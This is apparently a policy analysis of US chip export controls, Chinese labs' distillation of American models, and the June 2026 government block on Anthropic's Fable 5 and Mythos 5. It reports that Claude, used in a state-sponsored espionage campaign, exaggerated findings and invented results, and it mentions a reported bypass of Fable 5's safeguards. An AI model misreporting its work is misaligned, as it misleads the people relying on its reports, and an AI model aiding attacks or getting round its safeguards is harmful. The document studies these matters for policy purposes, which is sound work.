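Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that exporters needed a licence to ship to them. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the licence requirement for shipments still applied, even though the worldwide scheme did not. Anthropic cites a newspaper report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

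The new rule, which took effect on November 19, closes that gap for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" across all the compute a data centre provides to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster adds that data centres count as one if their operator networks them to share work, and that the requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips.

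The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. If the chips spend 40% of their theoretical capacity on useful work, a reasonable figure for a large training run, 760 of them would take about five years to complete a run of 10^26 operations and about six months to complete one of 10^25. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for experiments and for running finished models, but hardly enough for training a leading one.

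*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the government as saying it wants to keep companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that someone will pass them on. American-headquartered companies are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The limits on remote access do not cover computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written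 the rule, although BIS has to administer it.

### Megaspeed and Moonshot

Two cases from 2026 suggest how American chips may have reached Chinese labs despite the earlier rules, though the central claims in both are still allegations.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was once one of Nvidia's larger customers, and Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between them. US investigators have spent more than a year examining whether Megaspeed diverted advanced chips to China, and the Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). On November 23 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. American suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and Commerce will presume against granting one.

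The government's formal reason was a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not find that they had diverted chips, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it obeys the relevant laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

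The listing will probably cut off few new chips, because Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months earlier. It may have more effect on the machines Megaspeed already has, since listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates. Other departments had pressed for the listing for months. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) refers to reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. If those reports are right, the delay was more a problem of enforcement than of any gap in the rules.

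Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the allegation against Moonshot in July, a week after the company released Kimi K3. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports his claim that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States does not let companies sell chips of the GB300's generation to Chinese firms. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, also presents the chip claim as an allegation. Kratsios said only "likely", so even if Moonshot had the chips, he did not claim to know what it had used them for.

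It is also unclear whether everything he described was illegal. Exporters needed a licence to supply the servers to Moonshot. But using someone else's chips in Thailand may have been legal before November, because BIS had long held that renting computing power was not an export. The new rule includes claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

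According to financing documents described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, November 2026), Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for about $65 million. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. Reporters could not establish whether anyone had obtained an American licence.

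The deal's price was about 4.5 times the going American rate, so a Chinese lab paying it would get about 22% of the compute that an American lab gets for the same money. Even when export controls fail to keep chips out, they can therefore make compute much more expensive. The price also suggests that the chips matter, because a company that could do nearly as well without them would be unlikely to pay so much. But this is only one disputed contract, and it covers about 256 chips, assuming the usual eight per server. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached China. Most buyers may have paid far less.

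### How much computing power is at stake

In December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group published two scenarios for how American policy could change the balance of compute. Rhodium compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In Rhodium's transactional scenario, President Trump trades access to American chips for other things he wants from Beijing, and Chinese companies rent the chips through the big American cloud companies. The American advantage peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then shrinks. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on rented chips, suppress smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences, which raises the advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12. Rhodium assumes in both scenarios that the government stops smuggling and unregulated renting, so they differ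 mainly in whether Chinese companies can legally use American chips. Neither scenario covers what happens if enforcement stays as weak as it has been.

The results for 2030 depend heavily on how many chips China can make for itself:

| Policy | Chinese chip production | American advantage in 2030 | Chinese compute as a share of American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Grows slowly | 5 times | 20% |
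| Transactional | Grows quickly | 3 times | 33% |
| Strict | Grows slowly | 17 times | 6% |
| Strict | Grows quickly | 5 times | 20% |

The last column inverts the advantage, showing Chinese compute as a share of American compute. If American compute is the same in all four cases, strict policy takes away Chinese compute worth 13 or 14% of the American total, whether or not Chinese production grows fast. Fast production growth adds almost exactly the same amount, so by 2030 a successful Chinese chip industry could cancel out the whole effect of strict enforcement.

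The effect in 2027 is more certain because China has little time to build factories before then. If the American advantage in compute doubles from 6 times to 12 times, Chinese companies have half as much compute as they otherwise would. On Rhodium's figures, about half of Chinese compute in 2027 would therefore come through channels that Washington could close.

Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. Anthropic cites a study in which stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times China's compute, close to Rhodium's 12. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China if it banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any. That figure appears to count only new supply, whereas Rhodium also counts chips that China already has. The US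 advantage falls below 4 times if Nvidia may sell China the B30A, a scaled-down version of its current generation of chips. In the most extreme scenario, where every American chip company makes comparable sales, China obtains slightly more computing power than the United States. If these estimates are right, selling China newer chips would matter far more than the current trade in H200s.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House will keep the government from committing to either.

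### Does more compute mean better hacking?

A lab uses computing power to train a model, to run the experiments that show how to train a better one, and to run the finished model, whether for customers or for an attack. Chip limits affect each of these uses differently. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) divides them similarly when it argues that computing power still matters despite efficient Chinese models.

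Training the final version of a model takes less compute than many people assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Under the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 14,500 H200s for 100 days. If the estimate of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips is even roughly right, a large Chinese lab could plausibly assemble that many. A lab with less efficient methods than Anthropic's would need more chips to train an equally good model, but chip limits have probably not put a single large training run out of reach.

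DeepSeek is the usual example of how much a lab can do within the limits. Jin and colleagues note that it built V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. This shows that somewhat weaker chips were enough for a very good model, but the H800 was still a powerful American chip, so it doesn't show that a lab can do without American chips. BIS tightened the limits in 2023. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

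A shortage of compute should hurt experiments most. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms, meaning better methods of training and running models, account for most of the recent growth in capability, and he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chip controls don't restrict algorithms directly, but labs need compute to find better ones. They try many ideas on smaller models, discard most of them and check whether the rest still work at a larger size. A lab with half the compute can test fewer ideas, or must test them at smaller sizes, where the results are less informative.

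Its progress should fall by less than half, though, because a sensible lab drops its least promising experiments first and can copy published methods. Because a follower has less left to copy as it catches up, chip limits should hurt a lab that is four months behind more than one that is a year behind.

Scarcity may also push labs towards better methods. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards subjects such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. Their study measures what researchers published and cannot prove that the controls caused the shift. Even if they did, the controls would speed Chinese labs up overall only if more efficient methods made up for all the lost experiments. That seems unlikely for both leading labs and those that follow them, since a lab with plenty of chips can use the same methods and run more experiments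 as well.

Hacking ability in particular seems to depend on more than total compute. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score for writing exploits in about two months, and Z.ai's supply of chips probably did not change much in that time. Better training data or more practice on hacking tasks is a likelier cause. But practice also takes compute, because a model learns to carry out a long attack by attempting it many times while its developer reinforces what worked, and each attempt can run for hours. Chip limits could therefore hold back this kind of training even at a lab that has enough chips for everything else.

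Chip limits have the least effect on running attacks. An attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost roughly $42 in AISI's tests. At that price, 100,000 attempts would cost $4.2 million, which a government could easily afford. A chip shortage would therefore make little difference to an ordinary campaign. Searching a large part of the world's software for flaws would take far more computing power, so a shortage might force a government to choose its targets.

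### From compute to months

Rhodium's estimate for 2027 can be combined with the lag formula from the first section to see how much strict enforcement might achieve. Start with a lag of 5.5 months and a Chinese pace of 1.2, the rough estimates from AISI's tests, and let enforcement halve Chinese compute. What happens next depends on how strongly pace responds:

| Effect of halving Chinese compute | Chinese pace | Lag after two years | Gain from enforcement |
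|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1.2 | 0.7 months | none |
| 10% slower | 1.08 | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 25% slower | 0.9 | 7.9 months | 7.2 months |
| 50% slower | 0.6 | 15.1 months | 14.4 months |

Only the bottom row reaches Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months, and it assumes that pace falls in full proportion to compute. A slowdown of 10% to 25% seems more plausible, given the reasons to expect a smaller response, though no study has measured it. Strict enforcement would then set Chinese labs back by roughly three to seven months after two years. The starting pace is also uncertain, and the top row probably overstates how fast Chinese labs would catch up, since the last few months of a gap are likely the hardest to close.

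Anthropic could reply that its main reason for expecting a longer lead is missing from the table. It thinks AI systems will do more and more of the research that produces their successors, and whoever has more chips can run more of these systems. The American pace would then rise. The formula measures Chinese progress relative to American progress, so doubling the American pace would cut the Chinese figure from 1.2 to 0.6 even if Chinese labs didn't slow down.

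According to Rhodium, the underlying dispute in the argument over chips is whether AI that improves itself would give the leader a decisive and lasting advantage. If it would, a temporary shortage of compute in China could matter enormously. If the effects arrive gradually, the shortage gives the United States some extra months while China builds its own chip industry. Rhodium says Anthropic has another reason to want China held back, which is that it favours slowing American development for safety's sake and believes the United States can do that only if China slows down too.

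The rule on rented chips is the first real test of Anthropic's claim that loopholes have kept Chinese labs close to American ones. Every Chinese model in AISI's published comparisons came out before the rule took effect. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. A lab that loses rented chips then can still release models it has already trained on them. If Anthropic is right, the lag should start to grow in the second half of 2027, provided BIS enforces the rule and labs do not make up the loss with smuggled chips or by learning more from American models.

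## Does access to American models speed up Chinese ones?

Access to American models probably speeds up Chinese labs, because learning a solution takes much less computing power than finding one. Public evidence shows that training on American models' answers is widespread, but not how many months it saves. Copying seems to matter less for hacking than for other skills. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both caught up with models that Anthropic had restricted, so their developers could hardly have copied those models' answers on a large scale. Restricting access also has a separate aim, which is to keep Chinese hackers from using American models. That can work immediately, but it achieves less as Chinese models improve.

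### How distillation works

Developers call the strong model the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student. They throw out the teacher's bad answers before training the student.

Like any language model, the student writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability, *p*. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's choices become more probable. In mathematical terms, it lowers a quantity called the loss:

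loss = −(sum of log *p* over every token in the teacher's answer)

One of the teacher's tokens adds 2.3 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 10%, but only 0.2 if the student gave it 80%. After training on enough examples, the student tends to answer similar new questions roughly as the teacher would. A company that distils its own model can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other tokens, which carry more information. A rival usually gets only the text, so it needs more answers from the teacher.

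Chinese researchers have described using American models to train Chinese ones in their own papers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to improve a large model that Alibaba had already trained. Alibaba's researchers later used OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then scored and refined it before training smaller models.

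The saving can be large when the student is weak. A student that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries needs 1,000 tries on average to produce one correct solution to learn from, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs two. If each try is a simulated attack that runs for hours, using the teacher saves a great deal of computing power. But once the student succeeds in one try out of four, the teacher saves only two tries per correct solution.

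Distillation also saves labour. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use it to avoid building their own systems for producing training data.

Distillation takes more than access to a stronger model. The model being trained must already be fairly good, or it will learn to imitate the stronger model's answers without being able to solve similar problems. Training it also takes chips, which is why Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would hinder distillation. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* likewise urges the White House to address the link between distillation and advanced chips.

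Distillation alone also can't take a follower past the leader. A lab that only copied would trail by as long as it took to collect answers, train on them and release the result. Its lag could shrink to that length but no further, and *r*, its pace relative to the American one, would then settle at 1. To get any closer, it would have to make its own discoveries. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

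### What Washington alleges

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Newsday. OpenAI made the same accusation in February 2026. That month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web. In June Anthropic made a similar complaint about Alibaba to a Senate committee, citing about 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges (Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026)).

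The White House took up the complaint in April. In a memorandum, Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He promised the government would help American companies identify it.

Kratsios was more cautious about results in the memorandum. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he accepted that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* adds his claim that they can still do about as well on selected benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost. If that is right, distillation would make a Chinese model look closer to the frontier on familiar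 tests than it is. Results on AISI's private attack networks should be much less affected, because a student model can't memorize solutions to a network it has never seen.

Chow reports that in July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of using outputs from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The dates limit how much those outputs could have contributed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. If Fable 5 came out in June, as Mythos 5 did, Moonshot had at most about six and a half weeks to learn from it, less the 18 days when the June directive took the model offline. The remaining time, under four weeks, might be enough to collect examples for the last stage of training, which refines an existing model, but it is hardly enough to build a very large model around them. Older Claude models could have contributed for longer, since Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February.

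Outside researchers replied that the government had shown no evidence, and some credited Kimi K3's performance to Moonshot's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). But a lab that innovates can also use distillation.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory in September 2026. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and said that it made their development much faster and cheaper.

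### How Beijing and Chinese developers reply

When American officials raised distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, AsiaOne reported. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. The April memorandum is a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models, according to a commentary from Fudan University.

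The officials are right that distillation is common and not in itself illegal. The American complaint is mainly that Chinese companies broke the terms on which they got the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and they want to keep competitors from catching up cheaply. An answer is equally useful for training a Chinese model whether or not the lab was allowed to buy it.

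A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. Their views may be closer than they seem, because distillation could still be the largest of the five factors.

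### Can anyone measure the contribution?

The numbers in the accusations measure how much the labs took, which is a poor guide to how much their models improved. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so ten billion tokens of American answers would make up only 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token training set. But a few thousand well-chosen examples can change how a model behaves, which is why the Shanghai project needed so few.

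Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions against the labs, argues that the scale and persistence of the campaigns show that distillation is valuable to them. It also concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular lab, and that the debate has relied on disclosures by the American companies that were targeted. The agencies were much more confident in their September advisory, which came out later. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced in April, would require the government to investigate who is distilling American models and how. Just Security expects such an inquiry to show what part distillation plays in each lab's work.

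The US official was talking about AI models in general, but we can roughly estimate what the claim would mean for hacking. In AISI's tests, the Chinese lag fell by about 2.5 months in a year. If distillation was the main reason, it accounts for more than half of that, or at least 1.25 months. Without it, *r* would have been at most 1.1 instead of 1.2. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the labs' strategy, which suggests a larger effect, since Chinese labs might have lost ground without it.

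The record on hacking is some reason to prefer the smaller number. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, yet about four months later Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. Unless someone with access passed on a great many of Mythos Preview's answers, Z.ai must have reached that level through its own work and what it could learn from weaker public models. Distilling those models may have given Z.ai a better starting point, but would not have supplied the ability to build complete exploits.

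A lab could measure the effect by training the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without. Outsiders have to wait for an American company to cut off a developer's access. OpenAI suspended developers affiliated with Alibaba in June over suspected distillation, according to the Atlantic Council. If Alibaba's models have since fallen behind those of other Chinese labs, that would be some evidence that access mattered. The effect might take months to appear, because Alibaba would still have the answers it had already collected and could also use answers from other models, including Chinese ones.

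### Did safeguards keep Kimi K3 weak at hacking?

The Decoder suggests that the safety filters on American models also limit what a rival can copy. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers, it would have gathered plenty of material on programming and general knowledge but very little on advanced attacks. That would fit Kimi K3's results, which were good on ordinary benchmarks and poor on hacking ones.

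This is a reasonable guess, but GLM-5.2 was an exception even in July. It was relatively good at hacking, although its developer, Z.ai, is among the companies accused of distillation.

Kimi K3 was also weak only compared with the newest American models. Its score of 32.2% on ExploitBench was the highest of any open-weight model at the time, and not far below the 38.1% CAISI gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 two weeks earlier. Comparing scores from different reports is risky, as GLM-5.2's two scores show, but even without filters, an ordinary lag of a few months could explain most of Kimi K3's weakness.

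Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a better test, because Moonshot says it removed cyberattack material from that model's training to limit misuse. The possible explanations for Kimi K3's weakness predict different results for a successor trained this way:

| Why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking | Prediction for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| Filters kept attack examples out, and Moonshot had no good substitute | Still weak, even if its general skills improve |
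| Moonshot had not yet given its models enough practice at attacks | Strong with the attack material, much weaker without it |
| Its general skills were not yet good enough for long attacks | Stronger as its general skills improve, with a modest loss from the removal |

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's better-protected networks, even though AISI tested the version Moonshot had weakened, so the prediction in the top row was wrong. The bottom row fits best. Breaking into a network takes a lot of ordinary skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, debugging and keeping track of a long task, and a lab can't remove those without ruining the model for its customers. Practice at attacks probably helped too, since Moonshot says removing it hurt the model's performance.

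This doesn't prove that the filters had no effect on Kimi K3. Moonshot may have found other material in the three months between the two models, and only Moonshot knows how thoroughly it removed the attack data. AISI also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on whole networks, whereas Kimi K3 had done worst at writing exploits for a browser. GLM-5.3 is better evidence on that narrower skill, because it more than doubled its predecessor's score in about two months while American companies were still filtering their public models. If filters slow the growth of Chinese models' hacking skills, they delay it by months at most.

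Controls on model access therefore probably can't target hacking alone. If a Chinese model's hacking ability comes largely from its general skill, a control has to slow the lab's overall progress, and blocking answers about cyberattacks would leave most of the useful training material available. Such filters are still useful for stopping customers from using the American model itself to attack people.

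### Hackers who use American models

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on about thirty technology, finance, chemical and government organisations. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and disclosed it in November. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls it the first publicly reported cyberattack that was both large-scale and largely autonomous.

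Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, exploiting them and sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at only a few decision points. But the group broke into only a few of its targets, and the operators had to check Claude's work because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results. Outside analysts noted that most of the group's tools were simple and freely available. The extent of the automation and the number of targets the group could pursue at once were new.

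Cutting the group off would have taken away its tool that day without slowing any Chinese lab. Measurements of the lag would not show this benefit, because they compare what labs can build, not what hackers are using.

The benefit depends on what the hackers would use instead. At the start of 2025, the best open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier at hacking. If the gap was still about that size in September, losing Claude would have been a serious setback. By December 2026, a group in the same position could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well as an American model from June and refused none of AISI's tasks. But Kimi K3.1 Pro never broke into one network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into every time, so access to the newest American models could still determine whether an attack on a well-protected target succeeds.

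A legal ban would not necessarily keep people out, either. Anthropic already limits access to its models in China and Hong Kong under its own rules, and spies willing to break those rules are unlikely to stop because of a licence requirement. A government control would have more effect on open, lawful sales. The Atlantic Council cites a report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which export rules did not forbid. The Council argues that controls should follow ownership through subsidiaries and resellers, because a list of countries and company names soon goes out of date.

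Pushing hackers towards open models also has the drawback that no developer can watch what they do. Anthropic was able to discover the 2025 campaign and learn how it worked because the group was using Anthropic's service. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, the victims would have had to notice the attacks themselves. They might have done so. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that AI models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But defenders should not count on that as the models improve.

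Direct use does affect the pace of Chinese development when labs use American models as tools in their own AI research, which Anthropic says Chinese labs do. An engineer who uses Claude to write training software or analyse an experiment works faster even if the lab never trains on Claude's output. Anthropic does not say how much faster. The benefit should grow as models get better at research, but the Chinese models that the engineer could use instead should also improve.

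### Once the weights are public

Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that once a lab has published a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can use them for cyberattacks. Releasing a safer version later doesn't change the copies people already have.

Running the largest models takes far more memory than a home computer has. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. That fits on one large hard disk, but running the model would need the combined memory of about 20 H200 chips, or fewer with a compressed version. A government or a criminal group that can rent chips for a few hours could easily get that much.

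American regulators have largely accepted that they can't control published weights. The abandoned 2025 rule on model weights exempted open models, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a further exemption for some closed ones. The rule exempted a closed model if it was trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model. Restricting such a model would have achieved little, because anyone could download one as good. But each improvement in open models, including Chinese ones, would have shrunk the set of American models the rule covered.

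Khawam argues that export law can still work at certain chokepoints. If so, it has the most influence over a Chinese model before publication, when the government can restrict the chips a lab trains on and try to keep the lab from learning from American models. Both measures might make the next open model somewhat worse or delay it. After publication, the government could still try to control the equipment people need to run the model, but the control would have to cover someone renting 20 chips, and the new rule on rented computing power starts at the equivalent of about 760.

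Just Security describes an analysis which found that a few Chinese labs extract skills from American models, and others then pick up those skills from published methods and weights. So even if Washington cut off one lab, that lab could still learn from American models indirectly, a few months later.

Beijing has more power over this route than Washington does. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. Webster concludes that China has not decided how to balance the two. Anthropic believes Chinese labs are already starting to keep their best models private. If Beijing ordered them to do so, foreign criminals would lose access to the newest Chinese models, but the labs would develop at the same pace and the Chinese state could still use whatever they built. American and British testers would also find it harder to tell how far behind those models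 were.

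## What did the June 2026 block on Anthropic's models achieve?

The block probably set Chinese labs back by a few days at most. It lasted 18 days, covered two models and left every other American model on the market. It was more useful as leverage, because Anthropic added a safeguard and promised officials earlier access to future models. Whether officials had good reason to impose it depends largely on evidence they have not published.

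### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders, could use it. Dawn, citing a person close to the company, reports that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

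Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the White House learned of it. Around noon on June 12, officials asked to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter relaying Politico's reconstruction, describes three calls. Officials urged Amodei to withdraw the model and cited a National Security Agency review of Amazon's findings. Amodei said the bypass was narrow, asked for more time and information, and did not agree to take the model down.

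At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any country or give any foreign person access, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

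The White House and Anthropic disagree about the hours before the letter. Officials called the letter a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. Anthropic says it got a 90-minute deadline, no details of the threat and no earlier request. About four hours passed between Amodei's first call and the letter, long enough for both a long discussion and a short final deadline. But the accounts can't both be right about whether officials asked Anthropic to act voluntarily.

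### Why the government acted

The reported bypass was the immediate cause of the block. Rozenshtein recounts that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. On that reasoning, the block was meant to give the government time to strengthen its defences, and it could succeed without slowing any Chinese lab.

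Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the controls.

Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* relays a Wired report that the company at the centre of this concern is SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. SK Telecom had joined Project Glasswing in early June. The White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke its access, and Anthropic did so at once. SK Telecom denies having ties to China. It had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, though its parent, SK Group, has much larger Chinese interests.

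If Wired's report is right, it weakens the China argument for the June 12 order. Officials had already shut out the only user they are known to have worried about, just by requesting it. They may have suspected other leaks, but they have not described any.

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and denied that a phone call had prompted it. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI.

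According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the block and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with officials' stated reason for the order, which was that the safeguards were weak.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic objected within hours in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the bypass was narrow, that no tester had found one that unlocked the model's hacking skills in general, and that no developer can yet stop every bypass. Anthropic wrote that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if the government recalled every model with a similar flaw.

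It later tested whether other models could match what Amazon had obtained from Fable 5. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws. If that result is right, a Chinese hacking group gained nothing from Fable 5's finding, because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could already find those flaws.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, with a great deal of money at stake, and tested only what was in Amazon's report. The tests can't rule out that someone could have used the same bypass to get something worse. Anthropic's broader testing before the release is better evidence on that point because it involved the US and British governments and thousands of hours of attempts.

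About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. They wrote that models like Mythos are "quite good" at finding and weaponizing flaws but "are not uniquely good". CAISI's July results partly support that claim, because GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview each came out ahead on one of its two hacking benchmarks.

### Was it legal?

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown. The first lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

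The second power is poorly suited to a worldwide ban because it concerns a short list of countries, while the order applied equally to a Canadian engineer and a Chinese intelligence officer. According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick also did not explain which uses in military intelligence the models made possible.

The statute behind the first power requires interagency review and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed those steps. Kessler told Congress that is-informed letters do not necessarily need the interagency process used for licences. Even if that is true of such letters in general, it doesn't settle whether Commerce could skip a step that Congress required for this power.

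Lawyers also doubted that using a hosted model is an export at all, since users never receive the weights. BIS itself had said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The government's side has a reasonable argument based on the purpose of the controls. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless points out that the controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and considers a frontier model exactly the kind of capability they exist to govern.

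A good purpose does not extend what a statute covers, though. The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release of technology. It was much weaker for ordinary users, who made up nearly everyone the order affected.

No court ruled on whether the block was legal. Legion, a litigation-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A future administration could therefore impose a similar block with the law no clearer than it was in June.

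### How it ended

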